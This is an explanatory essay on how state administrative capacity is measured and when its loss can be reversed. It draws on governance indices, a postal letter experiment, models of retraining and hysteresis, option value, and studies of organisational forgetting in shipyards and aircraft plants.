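# Irreversibility in societal systems: when lost administrative capacity can and cannot be rebuilt

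## What state capacity is and how it is measured

State capacity is the ability of a state to carry out what it decides, such as collecting taxes, enforcing law and delivering services. Administrative capacity is the part of it that lies in the staff, knowledge, records, routines and systems of public organisations. Both take a long time to build. *State Capacity in Historical Political Economy* (Dincecco and Wang, 2022) recounts how this took several hundred years in western Europe, where the modern state began. Both can also be lost quickly, when a war scatters a ministry's officials or a government dismisses them. To judge whether anyone can rebuild the ministry, and how long that would take, one needs a clear idea of what it had before the loss and some way of measuring it.

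Dincecco and Wang define state capacity as the state's ability to attain its intended policy goals, whatever those goals may be. They treat it as latent, meaning that it can't be observed directly, because a state does not always use all the capacity it has. Scholars therefore infer it from indicators such as how much revenue a state raises, whether it runs a census and keeps population registers, and how many post offices it has in each county. This also means that a capacity can decay unnoticed while it is not being used.

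### What the definition leaves out

This definition leaves out much of what people expect from a good government, most notably democracy. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), who use "capability" rather than "capacity", point out in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* that a democracy can have little of it and an autocracy a lot. They cite some statistical support for separating the two: in Drumm's (2015) analysis of 45 governance indicators, ratings of government effectiveness and ratings of democratic voice fell into different clusters. Even so, countries with more of one tend to have more of the other.

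Capacity also does not depend on whether a state's policies are good. A state can carry out a harmful policy efficiently, or adopt an excellent one and fail to carry it out. Andrews and colleagues give the example of birth registration. Under the global convention on the rights of the child, governments committed to register every child at birth. More than 25 years later, countries such as Bangladesh, Nigeria and Uganda still registered fewer than 40% of children, even though they had had the right policy throughout.

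The size of government is harder to separate from state capacity, because scholars often use tax revenue to measure capacity. A state may collect little because it cannot collect more or because its voters do not want it to. Dincecco and Wang argue that this ambiguity matters less for earlier centuries, when most governments could not have taxed heavily even if they had tried. In a rich country today, however, a small budget is poor evidence of a weak state.

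A state's organisational form is distinct from its capacity. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, compared how rich countries recruit and protect their officials and found two clusters. Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Korea lean towards entrance examinations and secure tenure, while the Nordic and, to a lesser extent, the English-speaking countries make less use of either. Because both arrangements coexist with prosperity, a state that abandons one has not necessarily lost capacity, and a state rebuilding capacity need not restore its exact former organisation.

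### The parts of a tax office

Collecting income tax is one of the harder things a state does. Customs officers can stop a ship in port, but income arises in millions of private transactions, so a tax office relies on people to declare it, or on employers and banks to report it. For this reason, Dincecco and Wang measure a modern state's fiscal strength by the share of its tax revenue that comes from income tax.

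Collecting taxes requires several kinds of state capacity. The law must give officials the power to demand tax returns, inspect accounts and seize property from people who refuse to pay. Officials also need records to check a return against: a register of who lives and works where, earlier returns, and wage reports. Clerks and software find the mismatches, and an auditor decides which are worth pursuing. Much of that decision rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and often cannot fully write down. An experienced auditor may recognize, for example, that a restaurant with so many tables must buy more flour than it reports. All of this costs money. And because no office has enough auditors to check everyone, most taxpayers must pay without being audited.

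If one part of state capacity fails, the others lose much of their value. An auditor without records has nothing to check a tax return against, and a perfect case file is useless if no court will enforce the assessment.

A government can put some of these parts in place within months by passing a statute, releasing money and buying computers. It can also hire recruits quickly, but an auditor needs years of casework and older colleagues to learn from before she can take on a large company. Records also take years to accumulate. An office can copy surviving files in minutes, but if the files are lost, it cannot go back and observe what people earned a decade ago. Compliance is probably the slowest to develop, because taxpayers' willingness to pay depends on what they have seen the office do and on whether they believe their neighbours pay. Budgets and headcounts are the easiest figures to look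 up, but they mostly describe the parts that money can replace.

### Expert indices

Most comparisons between countries rely on expert judgement and survey responses. The best-known set is the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which score over 200 economies on six dimensions. The scores combine perceptions of government from 35 sources, including household surveys, surveys of firms and the ratings of commercial risk analysts (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Three of the six dimensions come close to state capacity: government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption.

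The statistical model behind the scores treats every source as a noisy signal of something that nobody can see. In the version in use since 2025 it reads

y(c,k,t) = α(k) + β(k) · (g(c,t) + ε(c,k,t))

where y is the rating that source k gives to country c in year t, g is the true level of governance, ε is the source's error, and α and β convert each source's own scale into a common one. Sources with smaller estimated errors get more weight. The result is a best estimate of g with a margin of error around it, and the margin widens where sources are few.

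An older series comes from the International Country Risk Guide, a commercial product of the PRS Group. The Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg averages three of the guide's ratings (corruption, law and order, and bureaucratic quality) into a single measure that goes back to 1984.

Andrews and colleagues put these two indices, and a third on public services from the Failed State Index, on a "Somalia to Singapore" scale from 0 to 10. For each index, 0 is the lowest score any country received in any year, typically Somalia's, and 10 is the highest, typically Singapore's. They call a state "very weak" below 2.5, "weak" from 2.5 to 4, "middle" from 4 to 6.5 and "strong" above 6.5, and acknowledge that these cutoffs are a convention. A typical developed country scores about 8. In 2012 India scored 4.61 and Bangladesh 3.26, and only 8 of the 102 developing countries they scored counted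 as strong.

A single figure for a whole country hides differences between its public services. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 and runs elections for the largest electorate in the world, while its schools, clinics and water services work badly. Dincecco and Wang, however, expect the indicators of capacity to move together closely enough that any one can serve as a proxy. That may be true for ranking countries, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular agency has lost its ability to work.

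### Ten letters to each of 159 countries

A direct test avoids relying on opinion by giving every state the same task and counting how often each succeeds. In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency*, Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) tested whether countries returned misaddressed letters. Between December 2010 and February 2011 they posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of the five largest cities. Each envelope had a real city and, where available, a real postcode, but the business and street were invented. It also had a return address in New Hampshire and a request in bold capitals to send the letter back if undeliverable. They waited until February 2012 for the letters to come back.

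Of the letters sent, 59% came back, and 35% came back within 90 days. Twenty-one countries returned all ten letters, and 16 returned none. High-income countries returned about 85% and low-income countries 32%, but income does not fully explain the differences, since Algeria, Barbados and Uruguay returned every letter and Russia and Panama returned none.

The experiment is valuable because it holds so much constant. All these countries subscribe to the same postal convention, which requires them to return such letters within a month, so differences in official policy cannot explain the results. The convention also makes the sending country pay for the return, so a poor country cannot justify keeping the letters by saying it has better uses for its money. Postal workers could not ask the sender for a bribe because the sender was in another country, and the envelope held a single sheet of paper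 so that nobody would have a reason to open it. The experiment therefore measures whether postal workers do what their government has agreed they will do.

Chong and colleagues found that return rates rose with ratings of bureaucratic quality and fell with red tape and teacher absenteeism. This counts against the objection that a sensible government might neglect so marginal a task, because better governments would then have had lower return rates.

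They also asked what distinguishes the good post offices, using an equation that economists normally apply to firms:

R = A · K^α · L^(1−α) · ln(S)

Here R is the number of letters returned, K is capital (measured by the number of letter boxes), L is staff, S is the number of misaddressed letters that arrive, and A is technology and management. Because the terms multiply, extra staff and equipment achieve little where A is low, as in the tax office.

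Equipment and technology together explained about 30% of the variation between countries. The most telling technology was a postcode database that lists street names, which lets a machine spot a false address at once. A government can buy such a database, so not everything that matters has to develop slowly. Civil service professionalism also mattered. An increase of one standard deviation on an index of merit hiring, career protection and similar features, roughly the difference between India and Japan, was associated with 108% more output per worker. The relative level of public pay made no detectable difference. Chong and colleagues caution that these comparisons between countries at one moment cannot prove that good management caused the good results.

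The letters and the indices sometimes give very different results. El Salvador is a weak state on the scale of Andrews and colleagues, yet it returned all ten letters, in 39 days on average, faster than Norway. Egypt and Ghana rank above it, in the middle group, and returned none. Luck may explain part of this difference, because ten letters is a small sample, but it is unlikely to explain ten out of ten in one country and zero in another. A post office that returns half of all such letters would return between two and eight out of ten in about 98% of trials. More likely, El Salvador had a good post office inside a state that did other things poorly.

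### How little the measures reveal about speed

The indices are rather poor at showing when a country lost capacity, which is a different task from ranking countries. The letter experiment does not help either because it measured capacity only once, but it could be repeated every year, since postage for the whole exercise came to less than $1,600.

The indices change slowly, partly because of how they are built. When a survey does not appear every year, the World Bank's team reuses the last answers until new ones arrive, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this can smooth out changes from year to year. Publication adds to the delay, since the World Bank usually releases its update in October and the 2025 edition covered years only through 2024. If an agency lost half its staff in January 2025, the loss could not affect scores until those published in autumn 2026, and then only if respondents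 had noticed it by that time.

The margins of error are also wide. Jiang and colleagues compared 2004 with 2024 and found statistically significant improvements in about 7% of economies and significant declines in about 6%. For government effectiveness, the share with a significant decline was roughly 0.5%, or about one economy worldwide. Yet Andrews and colleagues name Yemen and Syria as states that ceased to function during those years. Such countries had low scores to begin with, and the test is strict, but the index still hardly registers the collapse of a state, so it will not detect smaller losses such as the weakening of a tax office.

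Another difficulty is that some scores are relative. Until the 2024 edition, the World Bank's method fixed the global average at zero in every year, so if all countries had deteriorated together, their scores could have stayed the same. Between 1996 and 2012, the average country's score in the risk-guide series fell by 0.046 points a year on the ten-point scale, or about 0.7 points in all, while the average in the World Bank's series barely moved, as its design required. Jiang and colleagues use the revised World Bank series, which lets the average vary, and find a modest improvement in government effectiveness up to about 2016, so the two main sources show opposite global trends.

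Indices of state capacity agree much more closely on levels than on changes. Andrews and colleagues report correlations above 0.83 between the levels of their three indices, but only 0.55 between the growth rates of the two longer series. Even 0.55 overstates their agreement, because the risk guide is one of the World Bank's 35 sources.

Finally, experts and citizens judge partly by reputation, which may lag behind performance. A respected agency can probably keep its reputation for some time after its best people have left, and a reformed one may wait years for credit. Perceptions can also overreact, as when a recent scandal affects every answer. In the World Bank's data for 2013, Yemen scored 2.5 and Iraq 2.3. Those scores marked both states as fragile, but did not indicate that within a year or so Yemen would collapse and Iraq would lose territory to an armed group. Evidence of how fast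 capacity changes has to come from measures closer to the work, such as staff lists, output per worker and the time an office takes to settle a case.

A newer way to lose capacity is to hand work to AI systems, after which the people who used to do it leave or fall out of practice. Could a society regain that human capacity? Those who warn of "gradual disempowerment", the step-by-step loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, fear the loss might be permanent.

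## What it means for a loss to be irreversible

A useful definition of irreversibility depends on whether anyone can restore the lost capacity, and on what terms. If a ministry stops inspecting bridges, for example, it may or may not be able to start again. In a broader sense every loss is irreversible, since the ministry can never go back and carry out this year's inspections this year. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can't get the afternoon back. Because this broader definition covers every loss, it doesn't help anyone decide which ones to fear.

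### Five claims that sound alike

People who call a loss of administrative capacity irreversible may mean any of five things:

- Restoration is impossible. No amount of money, time or goodwill would bring back what has gone.
- Restoration costs too much. The state could do it, but only by giving up things it values more.
- Restoration takes too long to matter. A health ministry that needs ten years to train epidemiologists will not have them for next winter's epidemic.
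- Restoration needs outside help. The state no longer has anyone who can teach the work, but other states do.
- Restoration is feasible, but nobody who is able to do it wants to.

A loss may be called irreversible because rebuilding would cost too much, take too long, or require outside help, and each claim needs different evidence. Whether rebuilding costs too much depends on what the capacity would be worth, so a loss can become reversible because the country has grown richer or needs the service more. Whether it takes too long depends on the deadline. What counts as outside help depends on whether the system being studied is one country or several. A country that cannot repair a loss alone may do so easily with a neighbour's officials, but not if every country has lost the same capacity at once.

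A government's unwillingness to rebuild an agency is a political matter and is not evidence of how hard the work would be. An election can end it, but prolonged unwillingness can also make rebuilding harder. If a government refuses for twenty years, the people who could have trained new staff will have retired, and a later government that wants the agency back will have to look for teachers abroad.

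### The work and the organisation that did it

Whether a loss is irreversible also depends on what one wants to restore. Suppose a government abolishes its food inspectorate and later regrets it. It could reopen the inspectorate or give the job to local councils. If the councils keep restaurants as clean as the inspectorate did, the government has restored the function, even though the old organisation is gone. Heldring's finding that rich countries run their civil services in rather different ways suggests that a function can often be restored without rebuilding the organisation that used to perform it.

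David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, takes from the economist Kenneth Arrow the idea that every organisation has a "code", its own way of filtering information and passing it on. An inspectorate's code would include the abbreviations in its files and an understanding of which problems to report to whom. If the organisation changes its code, staff cannot recover what they invested in learning the old one. But many codes might work equally well as long as colleagues share one, so a new inspectorate needs a code but not necessarily the old one.

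Some public bodies are exceptions because they have to keep promises their predecessors made, such as paying pensions, which requires the old files and somebody who can read them. The opposite mistake is to restore the organisation without the function. A government can bring back an agency's name, building and job titles in a few weeks and still have nobody who can do an inspection. The safest test is to look at the work itself, as Chong and colleagues did by counting returned letters.

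### An inspectorate that needs 1,000 officials

How long rebuilding takes depends on what limits it. An imaginary inspectorate, for example, needs 1,000 trained officials and has lost some of them.

Suppose first that only experienced officials can train recruits. The number of new officials each year then depends on how many old ones remain. The rebuild rate is the share by which remaining capacity can grow in a year, before one subtracts current losses. If the rebuild rate is 11% and 6% of officials leave each year, the inspectorate grows by 5% net. Starting from N officials, it reaches full strength after

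t = ln(1000/N) / ln(1.05) years.

Now suppose that trainers are plentiful and money is scarce, so that the budget allows a net addition of 50 officials a year regardless of how many there are already. In that case

t = (1000 − N) / 50 years.

| Officials remaining | Trainers limit growth to 5% a year | Money limits growth to 50 officials a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 14 years | 10 years |
| 100 | 47 years | 18 years |
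| 10 | 94 years | 20 years |
| 0 | never | 20 years |

The two cases look similar after the loss of half the staff but diverge as losses deepen. Where money is the limit, losing ten more officials always delays recovery by about ten weeks. Where trainers are the limit, the delay grows as fewer experienced officials remain. Losing ten out of 1,000 adds about eleven weeks, while losing ten out of 110 adds almost two years.

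If both limits apply, the number of trainers limits growth throughout, because 5% of any number below 1,000 is less than 50. Extra money would then help only if the government spent it on more trainers. If 100 officials remained and the government could persuade another 100 to come out of retirement or move from abroad, rebuilding would take 33 years instead of 47. If no officials remained, the government could start only by bringing in outsiders.

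A reversibility threshold is a level of capacity below which ordinary institutional means can no longer restore what was lost. The inspectorate has no such threshold when money is what limits rebuilding. When rebuilding is limited by the supply of trainers, the threshold is zero trainers, or in practice the smallest group that can still teach the whole job.

The threshold is higher if some losses do not shrink with the organisation. Suppose private firms hire away an additional 20 officials every year, however many there are. The trainer-limited inspectorate now changes by 0.05N − 20 officials a year, which is zero at N = 400. Starting from 500 officials, it still recovers, but in about 37 years instead of 14. Starting from 100, it shrinks to nothing in about six years. The money-limited inspectorate, with the same 20 departures, still grows by 30 officials a year and can recover from nothing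 in 33 years.

A deadline creates another kind of threshold. If the country must have its 1,000 officials within 20 years and there is no poaching, the inspectorate limited by trainers has to keep at least 377 of them, while the one limited by money can start from zero. Anyone who claims there is a point of no return, as some do for human capacity displaced by AI, therefore has to show what limits rebuilding and whether losses continue as the organisation shrinks.

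These figures are simple arithmetic and leave out some features of real training. Recruits need some years before they can teach others, which would make recovery slower than in the table. In an emergency, trainers can take larger classes, which would speed recovery but lower the quality of training somewhat.

### When the cause has gone and the damage stays

The poaching example also shows how a temporary shock can have a permanent effect. At its full strength of 1,000, the inspectorate can train 50 new officials a year and loses 20 to private firms, so it can easily maintain its size. Then the government freezes hiring for several years, and the number of officials falls to 350. When the freeze ends, the budget, pay and rules are the same as before, but 350 officials can train only 17 or 18 new ones a year. Firms still take 20, so the inspectorate keeps shrinking.

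This is an example of hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its earlier state even after the cause of the change has gone. To save the inspectorate, the government has to do more than end the freeze. It could bring in more than 50 experienced outsiders, or raise pay until firms hire away fewer than 17 officials a year.

Hysteresis is different from slow recovery, because the inspectorate that needs 47 years eventually gets back to 1,000 without further help. In the first few years an observer could easily confuse the two, because both organisations would be far below strength. Staff numbers over several years would help to tell them apart, provided the government was actually trying to rebuild.

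### What grows up in the meantime

In practice, something usually takes the place of lost officials. When a state stops inspecting factories, the factories may hire private certifiers, and insurers may start to accept the certificates. Rebuilding the inspectorate then also means displacing the certifiers. Social scientists call this problem path dependence, in which early steps make some later outcomes much easier to reach than others.

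*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) distinguishes a loose meaning of path dependence from a strict one. Loosely, it means that earlier events affect later ones. Pierson cites the sociologist Andrew Abbott's example of a group that has organised 40% of its potential members, which is a sign of decline if it used to have 100% and of success if it used to have 10%. Likewise, an inspectorate with 400 officials is better placed to grow if it once had 1,000, because it probably still has the files and legal powers and can call its former staff.

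Pierson prefers the strict meaning, in which each step along a path makes it harder to leave. He illustrates this with an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again is two in three, and if the first ten are all red, it is 11 in 12. The first few draws are luck, but they change the odds of all the later ones. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, one more draw can shift the proportions by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

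The economist Brian Arthur, on whom Pierson relies here, identified four conditions that make technologies behave like this, and all of them could apply to the private certifiers. They have already paid for laboratories, so each additional inspection costs them little. They get better with practice. Their certificates become more useful as more insurers accept them. Students train as certifiers because they expect the system to last, which helps to make it last. A government might win the work back in the system's second year by offering free inspections, but the same subsidy would achieve much less in the twentieth year because the certifiers would be an established industry.

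David finds the same forces inside public institutions. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, consists of 12 regional banks because banks in the main financial centres influenced the 1913 law that created it. He also stresses that an organisation's rules have to fit each other. An organisation that recruits people for their family connections will find it hard to promote them on merit, so a reformer who changes one rule may have to change many others.

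All this protects working agencies as well as bad ones, yet a state can still lose capacity quickly, probably because closing an agency is much easier than redesigning it. A redesign needs new rules that fit together and people who have learned them, whereas a government can close an agency simply by not paying its staff.

### Is it a mistake that anyone could fix?

In the 1990s, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argued in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that much of the writing on path dependence fails to distinguish three situations, which they illustrate with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats. If the formats were equally good, earlier events determined which one won, but nobody was worse off. If Beta later proved better in ways nobody could have foreseen, people might regret choosing VHS, but they had not made an avoidable mistake. The outcome was a correctable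 error only if buyers had the information to choose better or could still gain by switching today.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the two milder situations are common. They doubt that avoidable errors often last, because people who lose from a bad arrangement have a reason to find a better one. They also reject the most famous example of such an error, the QWERTY keyboard. David had argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with QWERTY although a rival layout was much better, and he repeated a claim that retraining would pay for itself within ten days. If that were true, one would expect employers to have retrained their typists and kept the profit.

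Pierson replies that these corrections are much weaker in politics. The inventor of a better video recorder can patent it and raise money from investors, but nobody can patent a better tax office. Public bodies often have no competitors, politicians focus on the short term, and political institutions are usually designed to make change difficult. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concede that less is known about path dependence outside markets. The question is still open in politics, because Pierson gives good reasons to expect mistakes to last, but those reasons do not establish how often this happens.

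Whether a loss is irreversible is a separate question from whether it was a mistake. A country may be unable to rebuild its corps of telegraph operators at a reasonable cost, and have no good reason to do so. Closing an office may be a bad mistake even if the government could reopen it within a month. Showing that a loss is hard to reverse therefore does not show that anyone should have prevented it.

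### The value of keeping the option open

Deciding whether to prevent a loss is hardest when nobody knows if the country will need the capacity. Economists developed a way to think about this problem for natural environments, starting with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by Claude Henry the same year. The OECD defines their idea, quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

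Suppose that a government employs a team of reactor inspectors but has no reactors left to inspect. Keeping the team for another year costs 10 million. Next year parliament will vote on whether to build new reactors, and there is a 40% chance that it will. If it does, having kept the team will bring a net benefit of 50 million in later years. If it does not, keeping the team permanently will waste 50 million. Compared with closing the team now, keeping it for good has an expected value of

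−10 + 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 50 = −20 million.

So if these were the only choices, the government should close the team. But it can also keep the team for one year, see how parliament votes, and then decide:

−10 + 0.4 × 50 = +10 million.

Waiting is the best choice, even though the government will probably close the team. Waiting for the vote costs 10 million, and the information from it is worth 20 million.

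The argument for waiting holds only if the loss is irreversible, the future is uncertain and the government can learn more before it decides. If the government could easily rehire the same inspectors next year, it should dismiss them now and save the 10 million. If it already knew the result of the vote, it would have no reason to wait. And if it would know no more in a year than it does today, delay would waste money.

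Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to firms. A firm that cannot recover the cost of a factory should hesitate to build it, but should also hesitate to close it during a slump, because it would have to pay again to reopen. The product price that justifies opening the factory is therefore higher than the price that justifies closing it. This gap is another cause of hysteresis, because after a deep slump has closed the factory, a return to the old price may not be enough to reopen it. Similarly, a government office with high start-up costs that closes in a budget crisis can stay closed after its funding returns to the old level.

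Option value does not always favour keeping capacity. If the chance of new reactors were only 10%, waiting would lose 5 million on average, and the government should close the team at once. The OECD notes that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, as when a country buys equipment with only one use. Hiring officials for life is a similar commitment, so a government unsure whether it needs a new agency has some reason to delay creating it. Irreversibility generally favours caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, found that this rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

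Sunstein argues that option value captures only part of what people mean by irreversible harm. They may also mean the loss of something that has no real substitute, such as a species. No sum of money would be the same kind of thing as the species, though this does not make the species infinitely valuable.

### A burnt archive, an ignored court and a dispersed team

If a fire destroys the only known copy of a country's land records, nobody can restore the documents. Sunstein's second meaning fits this loss well, because no other evidence of who sold which field in 1950 would be quite as good. Officials can still restore the records' function by surveying the fields, listening to the neighbours and issuing new titles, which people can then use to sell land or borrow against it. This would be slow and expensive, and some rightful owners would lose their land because they could not prove their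 claims. If a university abroad turned out to have microfilms, outside help would solve much of the problem. Making a second copy before the fire would have been a cheap way to ensure that the records could be recovered.

A court whose rulings the government ignores still has its judges, clerks and law books, but people no longer expect others to obey it. More judges or a larger budget would not help. David, following the philosopher David Lewis, describes how a convention survives because everyone has seen others follow it and so expects them to keep following it. A police chief will enforce an unpopular judgment if she expects her superiors and colleagues to support her. Once she has seen several rulings ignored, she may stop enforcing them, and her colleagues then have one more reason to stop too.

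Nobody needs years of training to obey a court, so compliance could in principle recover very quickly. Those in power may simply not want it to. But hysteresis can remain after they have gone, because a new government that respects the court also has to convince everyone that others will respect it too. David gives a historical case in which a change of regime made promises more credible. The revolution of 1688 gave England a constitutional monarch, which fitted better with courts that enforced private contracts, and measures to establish the government's creditworthiness followed. Interest rates fell during the next century. The case is only a rough guide because England was gaining credibility rather than regaining it.

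If a government dismisses the twelve engineers who inspect the country's dams, it could undo most of the damage the next morning by rehiring them. They would still know the work and each other, and David regards such learned roles and codes as durable capital that improves with use instead of wearing out. But within a year or two some of the engineers will have better jobs, and getting them back will be expensive. If only six return, they may be able to do much less than half the work, because each relied on what the others knew. After twenty years most will have retired, and the government will need foreign engineers to train their successors. How long the government can safely wait depends on how quickly people forget work they no longer do and how much of it they wrote down.

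## How organisations lose working knowledge and regain it

The twelve dam engineers would leave behind drawings, inspection reports and perhaps a manual. People who try to revive an abandoned craft from its documents often find that something is missing, and it can take them years to work out what. So if the government dismissed the engineers, it might not be able to train replacements from the files alone when it needed them.

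### What a manual leaves out

An inspection manual might list damp patches on the face of a dam as something to look for, but most old concrete dams have some. An experienced engineer can tell a harmless patch from one that means water has found a new way through, but if asked for the rule, she would probably give an incomplete one. She might also not mention that one gauge reads low in winter, because all her colleagues know it, but a reader twenty years later would not.

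In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins observed this problem in British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser developed in Canada. His article *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that no laboratory succeeded using published papers alone. Those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some laboratories failed even with that help.

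Tacit knowledge passes between people mainly when they work together. Beginners do part of the real job, and experts correct their mistakes. Experts often realise that they know something only when they see a beginner get it wrong. A tax office that has stopped auditing large companies will therefore find it hard to teach anyone to audit them, even if it still employs its old auditors.

Some knowledge belongs to the group more than to any one member. Levitt and March (1988) describe an organisation's routines as recorded in a collective memory that often endures but is sometimes lost. Software can hold part of that memory. *Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) treats traditional rule-based systems as stable stores of knowledge, but warns that machine-learning systems introduce new risks because their predictions depend on historical data.

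### Measuring forgetting

Organisational forgetting is the measurable decline of an organisation's performance when it does not renew its experience by use. Most of the evidence comes from factories, because a factory makes the same thing many times and records the hours each one took. The usual starting point is the learning curve, which the engineer T. P. Wright described for aircraft in 1936:

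L = A · E^(−b)

L is the labour needed for one unit, E is experience, A is the labour needed for the first unit, and b describes how fast the factory learns. Wright's figures implied that the labour needed per unit fell by about 20% each time total output doubled.

In the traditional version, E is simply the number of units built so far, so it can never fall. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed it to shrink:

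E(t) = λ · E(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here q is the number of units built in a month and λ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If λ is below 1, recent work counts for more than old work, and a factory that stops producing loses experience every month.

Argote and colleagues applied this to American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels of the Second World War. The yards suited the study because several organisations were building much the same ship, at rates that changed over time. They found that knowledge gained through production depreciated rapidly, so a yard's recent production helped it more than the same amount of older production. The writer César Hidalgo, quoted in the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at 15% to 25% a month.

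This would mean that a shipyard could forget almost everything within a year. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used richer data from primary sources in the US National Archives to control for changes in what each yard was building. He found much lower rates of forgetting and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Hidalgo gives Thompson's rate as 3% to 6% a month, which is difficult to reconcile with zero. Thompson tried several forms of the learning curve, which may have produced different rates, but his own summary deserves more weight than Hidalgo's second-hand account.

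Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) also tested for forgetting in aircraft production, using labour records for 238 of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Demand was so unstable that annual output ranged from 4 planes to 42. These swings make forgetting easier to measure, because under steady production a factory that learns fast and forgets a little looks the same as one that learns more slowly and forgets nothing.

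Lockheed's labour hours per plane followed an ordinary learning curve for the first 112 planes. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had needed. The hours then rose to another peak at plane 181, in March 1980. A model with learning but no forgetting left about a third of the variation in labour unexplained. When Benkard accounted for forgetting and the introduction of a new version of the plane, that share fell to about 7%. His preferred estimate was that 96% of experience carried over from one month to the next.

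Monthly losses compound, so a loss of 4% a month leaves 61% of the experience after a year (0.96^12), not 52%. The table shows what each estimate implies for a factory that stops work entirely.

| Estimate | Experience lost each month | Left after a year | Time to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, upper figure | 25% | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Argote and colleagues, lower figure | 15% | 14% | 4.3 months |
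| Thompson, upper figure as Hidalgo gives it | 6% | 48% | 11 months |
| Benkard | 4% | 61% | 17 months |
| Thompson, lower figure as Hidalgo gives it | 3% | 69% | 23 months |
| Thompson, lowest possibility in his own summary | 0% | 100% | never |

With Benkard's learning parameter of 0.63, a factory that lost 39% of its experience during a year's stoppage would need about 36% more labour for the first plane afterwards than for the last one before it. After two years, it would need about 85% more. If the factory instead halved its output for good, its experience would eventually settle at half the old level, and each plane would take about 55% more labour. If public offices forget the way Lockheed did, an agency that kept its staff but handled far fewer cases would also gradually get worse at them.

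### Why the estimates disagree

Organisations can forget in at least two ways. Their workers may lose skills they do not use, or may leave and take their skills with them. Benkard points out that an organisation can therefore forget even when none of its members do. When Lockheed laid off workers in a slump, it often could not get the same ones back and had to train new ones. Its union contract made the disruption worse, because senior workers had the right to move into better jobs as they opened and to displace junior colleagues during layoffs. A single vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

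Benkard could not separate the effect of turnover from that of individual forgetting in his data. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* separated the two for ambulance companies and found that turnover had about twice the effect of decay in individual skills. Companies that keep their staff through a quiet period should therefore lose much less knowledge than those that dismiss them. This may also explain why *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge" in seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. Many government offices are more like that firm than like an assembly line, but it is only one firm, and it was working throughout those years.

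Product changes can also look like forgetting. A shipyard that switches to a more complicated vessel will need more hours even if its workers have forgotten nothing, which is why Thompson's control for the product mix matters. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the TriStar in 1978, and Benkard estimated that only about 70% of experience carried over between versions. The first of the new planes took about 25% more labour than one of the old type would have. When he left the change of version out of his model, the estimated loss of experience rose from 4.0% to 4.8% a month.

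Other disruptions may account for still more of the apparent forgetting. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's competitor, and knew how its MD-80 airliner was built. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they and Kleiner added parts shortages, strikes and airlines' demands for spare parts from unfinished planes to their model. The model then tracked the MD-80's costs closely, and forgetting played a much smaller part in the costs of Lockheed's L-1011.

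They also compared costs before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal, which they took as evidence against organisational forgetting. But strikers usually return to the same jobs, and managers keep working during the strike. Strikes are therefore evidence of how a short period of disuse affects a workforce that stays together, and provide little evidence about layoffs. They also lacked data on parts shortages for the L-1011 and had to use a proxy. Benkard had considered the 1977 strike and rejected it as the main cause of the rise in labour hours, because hours peaked more than two years after it ended.

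All of these estimates are also open to doubt because they measure forgetting as a departure from a learning curve. Thompson (2012) argues in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that there is too little direct evidence that organisations learn by doing in the way the curve assumes. If a yard's costs fell because it bought better cranes, a later rise in costs is not necessarily evidence of forgetting.

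The rates of 15% to 25% a month are probably much too high. Benkard's 4% is more credible for a plant with heavy layoffs and changing products, but it may well partly reflect parts shortages. None of these studies followed an organisation that had stopped work for ten or twenty years. By then most of the people have gone, and recovery depends on whether somebody else can learn the work.

### Could the world uninvent nuclear weapons?

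The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed the common view that nobody can uninvent the atomic bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed weapons designers and studied how the bomb had spread from country to country.

They start from the premise that published physics is not enough to design a nuclear weapon. Designers told them that computer models simplified what happens in an explosion, so somebody had to judge when the simplification mattered. The designers had developed this judgment by predicting test results and seeing where they were wrong.

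An exercise at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California gives good reason to doubt this premise. In 1964 the laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. By 1967 they had produced a design that experts thought would probably work. However, they never had to build it, and when they wanted to run an experiment, experienced designers worked out what the result would have been. The exercise suggests that able newcomers can design a fairly crude bomb on paper, but it is weaker evidence that they could design a warhead compact enough to fit on a missile.

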